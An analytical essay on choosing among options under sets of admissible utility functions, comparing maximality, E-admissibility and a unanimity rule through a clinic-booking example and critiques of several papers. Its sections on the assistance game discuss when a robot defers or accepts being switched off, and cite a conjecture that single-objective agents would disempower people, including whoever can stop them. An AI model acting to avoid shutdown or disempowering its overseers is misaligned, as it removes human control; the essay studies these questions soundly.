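Even with cardinal information, averaging the functions in a set requires weights and a common scale, which the set does not provide. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest score is highest, also requires a common scale. With the original numbers, maximin selects C, whose lowest score is 5. If the designer multiplies u2 by ten, A scores 20 and 10, C scores 5 and 50, and maximin selects A. Both sets represent the same preferences, so the designer cannot tell from the preferences which answer is right. A designer who uses such a rule has to supply the common scale and justify it.

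### Where a set comes from

Stated preferences are the most direct source for the set of utility functions. Each preference excludes the functions that contradict it, and the set is whatever remains. Suppose the practice considers only blends of u1 and u2, with weight w on u1. If the partners prefer A to B, w must be at least 9/28, or about 0.32. If they also prefer B to Q, w can be at most 2/3. Every remaining blend scores A above C, so these two preferences are enough to rank A above C without asking the partners to compare them. B and C stay unranked, because B scores higher when w is below 5/9 and C scores higher when it is above. The set does not record whether the partners find B and C hard to compare or whether nobody has asked them yet.

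A set can also come from disagreement between people. In Danan's model, each person has a set of one or more utility functions, and a group function is a weighted sum with one function from each person. The group ranks one option at least as high as another when its weighted sum is at least as high for every acceptable choice of weights and functions. If all weights are acceptable, the group ranks two options only when everyone's functions support the ranking. The group can rank more pairs if it agrees to exclude extreme weights.

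Danan also proved that a group's complete ranking must tie all options if it satisfies independence, ranks any two options using only the scores people's functions give to those two, and ties any two options that tie on everyone's functions. Suppose each person's functions range from favouring x by 5 points to favouring y by 5 points. Nothing distinguishes the two options, so a complete ranking must tie them. The conditions then require x and y to stay tied as the ranges narrow, even when everybody's functions favour x by at least 3 points. A group can avoid this result by accepting gaps in its ranking, or by giving up independence and judging each option by the least favourable of the acceptable criteria. Danan suggests combining the two by keeping the incomplete ranking and using the least favourable criterion only where that ranking has a gap.

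Data about behaviour are a third source, because several reward functions usually fit the same data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the hypothesis that people choose as badly as they can by their own preferences. A set that kept every hypothesis consistent with the data could therefore contain both a function and its negative. It would rank no option above another, since whatever raises one of these functions lowers the other. To get a useful set from the data, the designer has to assume something about how behaviour reflects values.

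### A robot that learns from forced choices

Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose between incomparable options can produce the inconsistent choices that are commonly assumed to be mistakes. They work out the consequences in the assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing it in advance. The robot first observes some of her choices, then considers replacing the status quo, o, with a new option, x. It can carry out x, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets x go ahead or switches the robot off and keeps o.

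With one utility function, uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer to the person. Suppose it thinks that x is equally likely to be 3 points better than o or 1 point worse. Carrying out x gains 1 point on average. Deferring gains 1.5 if the person chooses without error, because she will accept x only when it is better. Deferring to an error-free person is never worse on average than the robot choosing x or o itself. But if she sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her utilities, letting her decide can only do harm, so the robot never defers. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, whereas robots that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, did.

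To model forced choices, Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person with two utility functions weights them slightly differently on each occasion. If her weight on u1 averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, she will pick A over B about a third of the time, when her weight on u1 exceeds 0.32, but she will always pick A over E. A robot that attributes to her a single utility function with a fixed weight of 0.3 will treat each choice of A over B as a mistake. If it is also certain of that function, it will not defer to her.

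This last condition matters because a robot that remained uncertain might still defer. It might even detect the problem, since her apparent errors occur only between options where the two functions disagree. The argument therefore shows only that forced choices are risky when combined with overconfidence, which is weaker than the paper's claim that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start.

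The proposed remedy lets the person report that options are incomparable and gives the robot a vector payoff, with one number for each of her utility functions. The robot rejects an action only if another dominates it, for instance by being at least as good on every function and better on one. Benavoli and colleagues claim that this restores the earlier result, so that no action dominates deferring if the person chooses without error and the robot is uncertain.

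The paper's proof of this claim does not work. It applies the argument for one function to each function separately, as if deferring secured the better of x and o on all of them at once. But the person can choose only one option, and the model assumes she keeps o unless x is better on every function. Suppose that, relative to o, x is equally likely to be (+3, −1) or (−1, +3). She would reject x in both cases because it is worse on one function, so deferring gains nothing. Carrying out x without asking has an expected gain of 1 on each function, so it dominates deferring. The robot's ignorance has the same role here as the coin in the toss between A and B. The bell-shaped uncertainty the paper assumes can have the same effect. If the two gains are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, acting has an expected gain of 1 on each function, while deferring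 has an expected gain of about 0.91.

Benavoli and colleagues also claim, too broadly, that some other action always dominates deferring when the robot is certain and the person makes errors. In that case, deferring yields an average of x and o. If x and o are incomparable, the average is not worse than either of them on both functions, so neither dominates it in the ordinary sense. The claim therefore fails for exactly the pairs that vector payoffs are meant to handle. It does hold if the robot keeps only actions that are best on at least one function. Benavoli and colleagues partly concede this when they say that their results concern cases where one action is strictly better.

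The trouble arises because the robot averages over its uncertainty before it checks for dominance, so it is not a reason to stop people from reporting incomparability. A robot that followed a version of Negative Dominance would not prefer to act, since x is not better than o on either hypothesis. The guarantees also assume that communication carries no penalty and that the robot and the person have the same beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a person who makes no errors, and they acknowledge that different beliefs would undermine their results.

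Their proposal for making robots obey a shutdown instruction gives up continuity as well. The robot would compare actions first on obedience and consider its task only to break ties. A finite bonus for obedience wouldn't be enough, because the robot could outweigh it by completing more tasks. No set of utility functions of the kind in the theorem can represent this strict priority. The priority isn't a form of incompleteness either, since it doesn't itself leave any actions unranked. It works best for clear instructions. The paper notes that an equally strict rule against killing might forbid driving, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone.

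### Whether impossibility theorems call for a partial order

Eckersley derives the case for partially ordered objectives from moral principles. One of the theorems he takes from Arrhenius has four conditions, which in simplified form are:

- Quality: there is a population H, with equal and very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
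- Inequality aversion: for any well-off group there is a larger, badly off group such that spreading welfare equally over everyone, at a chosen level in between, is at least as good as having the two unequal groups.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.

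The conflict arises if we raise everyone's welfare in H slightly and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, producing a population H+. Inequality aversion implies that, if the added group is large enough, H+ is no better than a population L of the same size in which everyone has the same very low welfare. Egalitarian dominance makes a slightly happier version of L better than L, and quality makes H at least as good as that happier version. So H is better than H+, which dominance addition rules out.

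This argument uses transitivity but not completeness. Leaving pairs unranked therefore does not avoid the contradiction under the conditions as stated, because the quality condition requires H to be at least as good as the happier version of L. Eckersley avoids the contradiction by counting a condition as "uncertainly satisfied" when the pair it covers is unranked. In effect, this weakens the quality condition to the claim that H is not worse than any population with very low welfare.

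With quality weakened, a partial order can meet all four conditions. The easiest way is to rank only populations of the same size, but that gives no guidance when numbers differ. A set of utility functions can also rank some populations of different sizes. Eckersley mentions Broome's theory of a vague neutral level, which one can model with a set of functions whose neutral levels range from 0 to 10. Each function subtracts its neutral level from each person's welfare and adds up the results. If the neutral level is 0, 1,000 people at welfare 100 score 100,000 and a million people at welfare 1 score 1,000,000. If it is 10, they score 90,000 and −9,000,000. The ranking reverses, so the two populations are unranked, but adding a person with welfare 50 to either is still better on every function, and adding one with welfare −5 is worse.

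The theorem shows that every transitive ranking, with or without gaps, breaks at least one of the original conditions. This does not show that values are incomplete, because someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can reject the quality condition and keep a complete ranking. Eckersley replies that building such a choice into a high-stakes system would be irresponsible while people disagree about which condition to reject. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on the disagreement. The theorem supports it by ruling out a ranking that would satisfy everyone.

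Eckersley's second version of the argument assumes that a complete ranking is correct but unknown. Each candidate ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one condition has a probability of 1/4 or more. This describes uncertainty about which condition is false, which can exist even if the true ranking has no gaps.

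His conjectures about powerful agents do not follow from either version. He conjectured that agents with uncertain objectives would tolerate others in most cases, and that agents with a single, certain and open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower them. The first conjecture makes an exception for people who threaten a wide range of objectives, which may include the most important case, someone who can switch the agent off. She threatens nearly every objective the agent might have, so utility functions that disagree about almost everything else could all favour stopping her.

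## Three rules for which options remain permissible

When the functions in an admissible set disagree about which option is best, a choice function takes a menu, or list of available options, and returns those that remain permissible. If it returns both A and B, they need not be equally good, and picking one takes a further rule.

The best-known choice functions for this purpose come from research on imprecise probability, which studies decisions made with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them. Let U be the admissible set and X and Y be options on the menu.

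- Interval dominance rules out X if some Y has a lowest score above X's highest score: min u(Y) > max u(X), taking both the minimum and the maximum over U.
- Maximality rules out X if some Y scores higher than X on every function: u(Y) > u(X) for all u in U. Amartya Sen defended this rule for incomplete preferences, and Peter Walley for sets of probabilities.
- E-admissibility rules out X unless X is best, or tied for best, on at least one function: for some u in U, u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every Y on the menu. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed this rule in 1974.

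Every E-admissible option is maximal. If X is best on some function, no other option scores higher on that function, so no other option scores higher on all of them. Every maximal option is also permissible under interval dominance. If interval dominance rules out X, some option Y has a lowest score above X's highest. Y then scores higher than X on every function, so X is not maximal.

An option X is maximal if, for each rival, some utility function in the set ranks X at least as high. This function may differ from rival to rival. X is E-admissible if a single function ranks it at least as high as every rival. The two rules agree when there are only two options, because X then has only one rival.

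An option scoring 20 on u1 and 0 on u2 would count as E-admissible because it ties with A on u1, although A is clearly better. Troffaes avoids such cases by first removing any option if another is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere.

### The five booking options

Suppose the admissible set contains u1, u2 and all their weighted averages. The three rules then give different answers for the medical practice:

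| Option | Lowest score | Highest score | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q: present system | 4 | 4 | out | out | out |
| A: same-day only | 1 | 20 | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| B: named doctor | 1 | 10 | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| C: receptionist | 5 | 5 | permissible | permissible | out |
| E: clumsier A | 0 | 19 | permissible | out | out |

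Interval dominance removes only Q, whose highest score is below C's lowest. It keeps E because E's range overlaps with A's, whereas maximality removes E because A is better on every function.

C is maximal but not E-admissible. A is best when the weight w on u1 is at least 9/28, and B is best when w is at most 9/28. Even at 9/28, where they tie, both score about 7.1. C scores 5 at every weight, so it is never best.

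Like the coin toss between A and B, a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B beats C, with expected scores of 7.33 on u1 and 7 on u2. Troffaes gives a similar example, in which the gains depend on a coin whose probability of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 however the coin lands, and no other single bet is better for every probability in that range. But choosing between two other bets at random, with chances of 20% and 80%, gives an expected gain of 2.4 however the coin lands. Troffaes concludes that the bet paying 2.35 should perhaps not count as optimal.

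This can't happen to an E-admissible option. If X is best on some utility function, no prize in a lottery scores higher than X on that function, so the average of the prizes' scores can't be higher either.

Maximality and E-admissibility also agree on larger menus if three conditions hold: the menu includes every lottery over its options, the optimizer scores lotteries by expected utility, and the admissible set is closed and includes all weighted averages of its members. Under these conditions, if an option is not best on any function, a single lottery beats it on every function. In the booking example, both rules would return A, B and every lottery between them, since these lotteries tie with A and B when w is 9/28.

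Without the condition about averages, E-admissibility can give odd results. Suppose a further option, D, scores 8 on both functions. No lottery over the other options beats D, and D is best for weights between about 0.22 and 0.37. But if the admissible set contains only u1 and u2, E-admissibility rules D out because it is best on neither. Maximality permits D with or without the averages, because adding them to the set does not change the partial order.

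Someone who accepts Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance will reject the lottery argument against C, since neither of the lottery's prizes is better than C.

### Should a compromise be permissible?

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, defends E-admissibility with an example about the Iraq War. George and Tony must agree on a policy. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once last, while Tony ranks them in reverse. Phased withdrawal is maximal however little either of them likes it, because neither alternative is better than it on both rankings. Levi thinks that permitting it in every such case abandons a standard of rational choice. On his view, a rational agent may choose an option if and only if it is best by some permissible valuation.

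Levi would forbid the compromise when it is "second worst", meaning closer to the worst option than to the best for both men. If each man's favourite scores 1 and his least favourite scores 0, the compromise scores some x for George and some y for Tony. A lottery that gives George's favourite with probability p, and Tony's otherwise, is worth p to George and 1 − p to Tony. It beats the compromise for both men if p is above x and 1 − p is above y, and such a p exists exactly when x + y is below 1. Levi's condition, that x and y are both below 0.5, is therefore sufficient to exclude the compromise but not necessary, although he treats it as both. A compromise scoring 0.9 for George and 0.05 for Tony is also excluded, even though George thinks it nearly ideal. On the same scale, C scores 4/19 on u1 and 4/9 on u2, a total of about 0.65. It would become E-admissible if it scored about 7.1 on both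 of the original functions.

Levi also requires the weighted averages to be permissible. He argues that an average preserves every comparison on which George and Tony agree, and that people who suspend judgment between two views should not rule out the positions in between. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish accept E-admissibility but don't require every average to be permissible. They proved that when two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, averaging their expected utilities can conflict with comparisons on which they agree. Levi replies that one should average probabilities and utilities separately, then allow every combination of the two. A designer who builds an admissible set from several people's opinions faces the same issue if those people disagree about facts as well as values.

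A defender of maximality can point out that C is the only change to the booking system that scores above the present system on every function. A loses three points on u2, and B loses three on u1. If the practice follows E-admissibility and will not decide by lottery, it must choose an option that scores below the present system on some function, and it may not choose C. Levi can answer that by choosing C the practice turns down a lottery with higher expected scores on both functions. But that gives little reason to avoid C if the practice can't use a lottery, or if its partners would regret the result whichever option the lottery picked.

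The dispute also matters for Goodhart failures. C is not E-admissible because A and B each score so high on one function. If A had scored 8 and 1, and B had scored 1 and 8, C would have been best at equal weights. A more thorough search tends to find options with more extreme scores, which push compromises out of the E-admissible set. Extreme scores are also the ones a faulty measure is most likely to have overstated. Suppose A's score of 20 on u1 should have been 4. C is then better than A on both functions, but E-admissibility applied to the faulty score would permit A and forbid C. Maximality would permit both, which wouldn't prevent the failure but would leave a cautious default able to select C.

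*Optimization and Beyond* (2024) raises a different objection to maximality. Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi camp, has to choose which of her two children will live. Neither outcome is better, so both are maximal. If choosing a maximal option is always justified, then Sophie has a justified choice and does not face a hard one, which seems wrong. The article also gives a more general argument. Suppose a reasoned choice is possible from a menu, and also between the chosen option and a new one. Then adding the new option to the menu should not create a hard choice. But every menu of two options has a maximal one. If that is enough for a reasoned choice, one can build any finite menu one option at a time without creating a hard choice, so hard choices would not exist.

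This objection doesn't favour E-admissibility over maximality. Sophie has only two options, so the two rules agree, and both options are E-admissible if, for each child, some permissible valuation favours that child. *Optimization and Beyond* does not assess Levi's rule, because the rule needs additional mathematical structure. The objection is also weaker when an optimizer uses maximality only to eliminate worse options, since this doesn't imply that its reasons settle the choice among the rest.

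### Menus that grow and shrink

An optimizer rarely has all its options available at once, so it matters how each rule responds when options are added or removed. Under all three rules, an option that is ruled out stays ruled out when more options are added. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020) includes this property among its axioms for coherent choice, and economists often call it Chernoff's condition.

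A more demanding condition, property β, requires that if two options are both permissible on a menu, then on any larger menu either both are permissible or neither is. Levi acknowledges that E-admissibility violates it, but so does maximality. Both rules permit Q and A when these are the only options, but forbid Q and still permit A once C is added. Any rule that permits both of two unranked options will violate property β in this way when a small improvement on one of them becomes available, so the property is no reason to prefer maximality to E-admissibility.

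Maximality satisfies property γ, but E-admissibility does not. The property requires that an option permissible on each of two menus be permissible on the combined menu. *Optimization and Beyond* gives the example that if one of a university's best teachers of classical logic is also one of its best teachers of non-classical logic, she is one of its best logic teachers. Against A alone, C is best when the weight on u1 is below 4/19, or about 0.21. Against B alone, it is best when the weight is above 5/9, or about 0.56. So C is E-admissible on each of these menus but not on the combined menu, because no single weight makes it best against both A and B.

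This can look arbitrary. Suppose the practice is considering A and C, and then learns that its doctors would also accept B. E-admissibility now forbids C, although B is not better than C. If the doctors change their minds, C becomes permissible again. Levi accepts that whether an option is permissible depends on which other options are available. This can be justified, because the valuations that favoured C over A were those that gave continuity a lot of weight, and they all favour B once it is available.

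Maximality has a corresponding weakness. *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019) discusses a mixing property, which requires that any option ruled out when lotteries over a menu are available also be ruled out when they are not. E-admissibility satisfies this property, but maximality violates it because C is permissible until the practice can choose the lottery between A and B.

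No rule can satisfy both property γ and the mixing property in the booking example if it permits C against A alone and against B alone, forbids C when the lottery is available, and meets Chernoff's condition. Property γ would require the rule to permit C on the menu of A, B and C, but the mixing property would require it to forbid C there. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether pairwise comparisons or possible lotteries should decide what is permissible.

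If the designer has only pairwise comparisons, there is a good case for maximality. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) reports that maximality is the most conservative coherent choice function that reflects a given set of pairwise choices, so it rules out only what those choices require. E-admissibility needs more information than pairwise comparisons provide. If C scored 7.5 instead of 5 on both functions, it would be E-admissible, even though the partial order of the five options would be the same. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives the exact conditions under which a pattern of choices fits maximality or E-admissibility for some set of probabilities.

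### From sets of probabilities to sets of utilities

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes how the problem arises for beliefs when an imprecise forecast, unlike a precise one, does not give a decision-maker a complete ranking of her actions. Troffaes also assumes uncertain beliefs and a single utility scale. His results can be applied to uncertain or indeterminate values by replacing the two sides of his coin with u1 and u2, and the probability of heads with the weight on u1. The proofs about lotteries and about which options survive each rule then work as before.

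Interval dominance is harder to transfer because it compares one option's score on one function with another option's score on a different function, so, like maximin, it needs a common scale. If the designer multiplied u2 by ten, Q's scores would run from 4 to 40. Q would then remain permissible under interval dominance because its highest score would exceed C's lowest, which is still 5, even though C is better on both functions. Rescaling does not affect maximality, or E-admissibility when all weighted averages are permissible. If the designer allows only some range of weights, E-admissibility requires restating that range in the new units.

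Interval dominance takes less computation to check than maximality when there are many options. In Troffaes's setting, the optimizer finds an option's lowest or highest expected score by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. For n options, interval dominance requires 2n programs and maximality requires n² − n, so 1,000 options require 2,000 and 999,000 programs respectively. E-admissibility requires only n programs, but each is larger because it must find one probability distribution under which an option is at least as good as every other. If the optimizer also has to consider lotteries, the known method for E-admissibility can take up to n! programs. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter because it never removes a maximal or E-admissible option.

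The rules take less computation to apply when the admissible set consists of a few known utility functions and their averages. The averages don't change the partial order, so the optimizer can apply maximality by comparing scores on only the original functions. For E-admissibility, it still has to search for suitable weights for the averages.

Planning several steps ahead favours maximality and E-admissibility over interval dominance. Dynamic programming saves much computation by solving the last step first and discarding poor continuations. Troffaes notes that this method cannot be used with interval dominance, and the booking example shows how it can fail. At the last step, C rules out Q. Suppose two plans start with a coin toss, where heads leads to A in both plans, and tails leads to C in one and Q in the other. Their expected scores on u1 and u2 are 12.5 and 3 for the plan with C, and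 12 and 2.5 for the plan with Q. These ranges overlap, so both plans remain permissible under interval dominance, although an optimizer working backwards would already have discarded the plan with Q. Maximality removes the plan with Q whichever way the optimizer does the calculation, because the plan with C scores higher on both functions.

An optimizer can also work through a long menu in batches if its choice function is path-independent, meaning that C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ T), where C(S) is the set of options the function returns from menu S. Discarding the rejected options from one batch before adding the next doesn't change the result. Benavoli and colleagues treat path independence as a minimal requirement of rationality, and both maximality and E-admissibility meet it. But the optimizer has to keep every surviving option. If it picks option C from a menu of A and C and discards A, it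 can then pick C again from a menu of B and C, and finish with an option that is not E-admissible on the full menu.

### Learning from the options people keep

Machine-learning researchers have begun to infer utility functions from choices in which people may keep several options. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) describes a method that estimates how many utility functions a person has and what they are. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and the uncertainty of that estimate, and it outperformed earlier methods in simulations. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) applies the approach to the assistance game between a robot and a person.

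The robot has to assume something about the rule the person uses. Menus of two options can't reveal the rule, because maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options from them. Larger menus can also leave it unclear. In the version of E-admissibility that Benavoli and colleagues use, an option must be best on one of the person's own functions, and being best on an average of them isn't enough. Under this rule, a person with the functions u1 and u2 would keep A and B from a menu of A, B and C. If she keeps all three, she may be applying maximality to two functions, or she may have a third function on which C is best. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains that a pattern of choices fits maximality for some set of strict rankings exactly when it satisfies Chernoff's condition, property γ and a third condition, that removing rejected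 options never enlarges the set of permissible ones. Choices can be less consistent than this and still fit the rule of being best on at least one function.

Benavoli and colleagues (2025) combine parts of both rules in the formula that connects a person's functions to her choices. It requires that no kept option be better than another kept option on every function, and that no rejected option beat all the kept ones on any function. For the menu of A, B and C, the formula gives probability 1 both to keeping A and B and to keeping all three, so that menu gives the robot no evidence about whether she considers C permissible.

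Levi's version of E-admissibility also requires cardinal information, because it averages the functions, and choices between sure options don't provide that information. Suppose the robot learned a version of u1 that scored C at 15 and Q at 14 and left the other three options unchanged. This version would predict the same choices between sure options, but C would be best at a weight of 9/28, where it scores about 8.2 against 7.1 for A and B. To find out whether C is E-admissible in Levi's sense, the robot would also have to observe the person choosing between lotteries.

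## Acting only on improvements every admissible utility endorses

Maximality and E-admissibility both permit the practice to offer only same-day appointments (A), although that would take it from 4 to 1 on u2. A more cautious rule picks out one option as the baseline, usually whatever happens if the optimizer does nothing, and lets the optimizer leave it only for a unanimous improvement. This is a change that no admissible utility function ranks as worse and at least one ranks as better. If d is the baseline and U is the admissible set, the optimizer may move to x only if

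u(x) ≥ u(d) for every u in U, and u(x) > u(d) for at least one u in U.

If no available option meets this condition, the optimizer stays at d.

### The guarantee

Under this rule, the optimizer either stays at the baseline d or moves to an option that scores at least u(d) on every admissible utility function u. If it keeps moving this way, taking each new option as the next baseline, every score remains at least as high as it was at the start. The same is true of any weighted average of the functions with non-negative weights, because an average can't fall unless one of its parts does.

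The proof holds however hard the optimizer searches. With a single proxy, a longer search can lead further into the region where the proxy diverges from the values. Under the unanimity rule, a longer search finds more candidates, but each has to meet the same condition. In the booking example, the practice can move from the present system (Q) to hiring a receptionist (C), which raises both scores from 4 to 5. It cannot adopt A, which loses 3 points on u2, or named doctors (B), which loses 3 points on u1. If a longer search turned up R, a drop-in clinic that keeps no patient records and scores 200 on u1 and −50 on u2, the rule would exclude it too, because R scores lower than Q on u2.

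The rule needs no common scale, because it never compares values across functions. But it ignores the size of the gains. The practice gives up 16 points on u1 to avoid losing 3 on u2, and would do the same if A's gain on u1 were 16,000. Unanimous improvements may also become rare when the set contains many functions.

### What the proof assumes

The set has to represent the values at stake, since a value that no function records can fall without limit while every score rises.

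The rule also needs the right baseline. If the practice had already adopted A, the rule would keep it there, because every other option in the original table lowers u1. Yet the practice could never have reached A from Q under the rule. A baseline can also be out of date. Suppose doctors are leaving, so the present system will score only 2 on each function next year, while a reorganisation would score 3. Compared with today's scores of 4, the reorganisation is a loss, so the rule forbids it and the practice ends up with 2.

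Finally, the optimizer has to predict the consequences correctly. Suppose every candidate change would really lower both scores by 1 point, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point on each function. Each change has about a 2.5% chance of looking like a gain on both. An optimizer that examines 10 such changes has a 23% chance of finding at least one false improvement, and one that examines 100 has a 92% chance. So with faulty predictions, searching harder does make the outcome worse. Requiring a predicted gain of at least 2 points on each function would reduce each change's chance of being accepted to about 2 in a million, but it would also rule out C.

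### Which improvement comes first

Several options can be unanimous improvements on the baseline without being unanimous improvements on each other. Suppose the practice could also fill cancelled slots on the same day (F), which scores 14 on u1 and 4 on u2, or write each patient's usual doctor on her file (K), which scores 4 on u1 and 9 on u2, and that it can't combine these changes. C, F and K are all unanimous improvements on Q, but once the practice has adopted one of them, it can't move to either of the others, because one of its scores would fall. F improves only u1, and K improves only u2. If the practice starts with C, it can't later move to F and gain nine points on u1, because it would lose the one point that C gained on u2.

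Whoever sets the order in which the optimizer considers options can therefore decide which values gain most. A partner who cares mainly about speed could propose F first, and every step would comply with the rule. Considering all three options at once makes the choice visible but doesn't settle it, because the three are unranked.

A designer can reduce the effect of order by keeping Q as the baseline throughout. The practice could then move from C to F, since F is at least as good as Q on both functions. But this version doesn't protect gains already made, so the practice could go on from F to K and lose all ten points it had gained on u1.

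### Why the result can look like a single utility function

An optimizer that has taken every unanimous improvement it can find ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that allow no further unanimous improvement. Suppose the set of feasible scores is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible options' scores is also feasible. Then every option on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the admissible functions, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. Allowing lotteries over options makes the set convex if the optimizer scores them by expected value.

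The proof is geometric. Each option corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its scores. Let s be a point on the frontier. The points that score higher than s on every function form a convex region, which contains no feasible point because such a point would be a unanimous improvement on s. The feasible set is also convex, so by the separating-hyperplane theorem a flat boundary (a line, if there are two functions) separates it from the higher-scoring region. The boundary passes through s because the higher-scoring region comes arbitrarily close to s. It is called a supporting hyperplane of the feasible set, because the set touches it at s and lies entirely on one side. Some weighted sum of the scores is constant along the boundary, and no feasible point has a larger sum than s. The weights can't be negative, because the higher-scoring region extends without limit as any score increases,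 and a negative weight would put part of it on the wrong side of the boundary.

For the original five options and the lotteries between them, the frontier runs from A to B, and every lottery on it maximizes the weighted sum that puts 9/28 on u1. Starting from Q, the unanimity rule lets the practice reach the frontier lotteries that give A a chance between 3/19 (about 16%) and 2/3 (about 67%). An observer who saw only the final choice could attribute it to a single-utility maximizer. Without lotteries, the feasible set isn't convex and the result fails, because C is on the frontier but maximizes no weighted sum.

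This doesn't cancel the guarantee, because the weights describe where the optimizer stopped, and it didn't use them to get there. An optimizer that maximized the sum with weight 9/28 would treat A as no worse than the lotteries, and with any higher weight it would choose A and let u2 fall to 1. If R becomes available, the maximizer switches to it, because R's weighted sum is about 30, compared with 7.1 for A and B, but the unanimity rule still forbids R.

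John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem also leads to weighted sums. As Danan states it, if individuals and society all rank risky options by expected utility, and society respects unanimity, society must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that the weights must stay the same when the individuals' utilities change, provided society ranks two options using only the scores of those two. Both theorems assume society's ranking is complete, an assumption the unanimity rule doesn't make. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses a different argument, that a committee of utility maximizers would complete its preferences through contracts between its members, but this argument depends on what the committee can do over time.

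### Gambling between unranked options

If the optimizer scores lotteries by expected value, a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B is a unanimous improvement on Q, with expected scores of 7.33 on u1 and 7 on u2. But neither A nor B is a unanimous improvement on its own. If A comes up, u2 falls from 4 to 1, and if B comes up, u1 does. The improvement is guaranteed only in expected score, and the lottery's actual outcome is certain to be below the baseline on one function.

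Negative Dominance excludes this gamble, since it requires at least one of the prizes to be better than Q. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* motivates the principle with a collector called Mira. One trade would give her four matchsticks for two marbles, and another would give her four marbles for two matchsticks. She can't rank either trade against keeping what she has. A coin toss between them has an expected gain of one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept for certain. But she will get one of the trades, not the expected gain. Since she doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, it is hard to see what could explain a preference for the toss. The expected gain also doesn't show which gains come with which losses. A toss between gaining four of each and losing two of each has the same expected gain, but one of its prizes is better than what she has.

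Someone might simply blame the practice of averaging marbles and matchsticks together. But Lederman derives the same conflict by averaging only one good at a time:

1. Mira values each good linearly and is neutral about risk. A toss that wins or loses her four matchsticks is therefore exactly as good as keeping what she has, and so is a toss that wins or loses her four marbles.
2. By independence, a fair four-sided die that offers these four results is also exactly as good as keeping what she has.
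3. Now improve two of the results. When she would lose four matchsticks she also gets four marbles, and when she would lose four marbles she also gets four matchsticks. The improved roll is better than keeping what she has.
4. Two of the results now bring four marbles, one with no change in matchsticks and one with a loss of four. Averaging only the matchsticks, a toss between them is as good as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. A toss between the other two results is likewise as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
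5. By independence, the improved roll is exactly as good as a toss between the two trades. So that toss is better than keeping what she has.

Negative Dominance contradicts the last step, so anyone who accepts Negative Dominance must reject independence or the first step's claim about single goods. For those who keep independence, Levi's E-admissibility makes the conclusion somewhat less odd. If Mira could make either trade or keep what she has, E-admissibility would already forbid her to keep what she has, so it would not be surprising if she preferred the toss. Lederman finds this prohibition implausible, because Mira may keep what she has when only one of the trades is available.

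Lederman's alternative gives up independence. It scores a lottery by expected value only if every two of its prizes are ranked against each other. The theory is consistent, but he could not find a simple utility function, or set of functions, that represents it. He also says he lacks a good explanation of why independence should fail in these cases. It would be hard to build an optimizer on this theory as it stands.

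A designer can keep both independence and Negative Dominance by giving up the claim about single goods. Lederman proves this is possible with a set that includes functions with sudden jumps. In the booking example, let u3 be 1 for any option that scores at least 4 on both u1 and u2, and 0 otherwise. Q and C score 1, while every lottery between A and B scores 0, so the unanimity rule now excludes those lotteries. But u3 treats a shortfall of a hundredth of a point the same as a shortfall of 50 points, and few people would accept that as a precise meaning of "good access". Adding u3 also excludes a lottery with a 99.9% chance of scoring 100 on both u1 and u2 and a 0.1% chance of scoring 3 on both, because the lottery scores 0.999 on u3 and Q scores 1.

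### Before or after the coin lands

A designer has to decide whether to apply the unanimity rule to an action's expected scores or to its scores in every possible outcome.

Checking every result protects the actual outcome, but almost any real change carries some risk. If the new receptionist has a 1% chance of muddling the bookings and lowering both scores to 3, this version of the rule forbids C.

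It can also give odd answers when the baseline is uncertain. Suppose the practice will get A if a coin lands heads and B if tails. It could instead have a slightly improved B on heads and a slightly improved A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are unranked, so there is no improvement when heads and tails are checked separately. But the second arrangement offers the same chances of better prizes. The philosopher Caspar Hare devised this puzzle, and Lederman thinks a rational person must take the second arrangement. Negative Dominance allows this, because it compares prizes regardless of how the coin lands.

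Using expected scores lets the optimizer take ordinary risks, but it also lets extreme options back in as possible outcomes of a lottery. A lottery with a 5% chance of R, the drop-in clinic, and a 95% chance of B has expected scores of 10.95 and 7, so it counts as a unanimous improvement on Q. If R's score of 200 on u1 should have been 20, the lottery's correct expected score on u1 is 1.95, well below the baseline.

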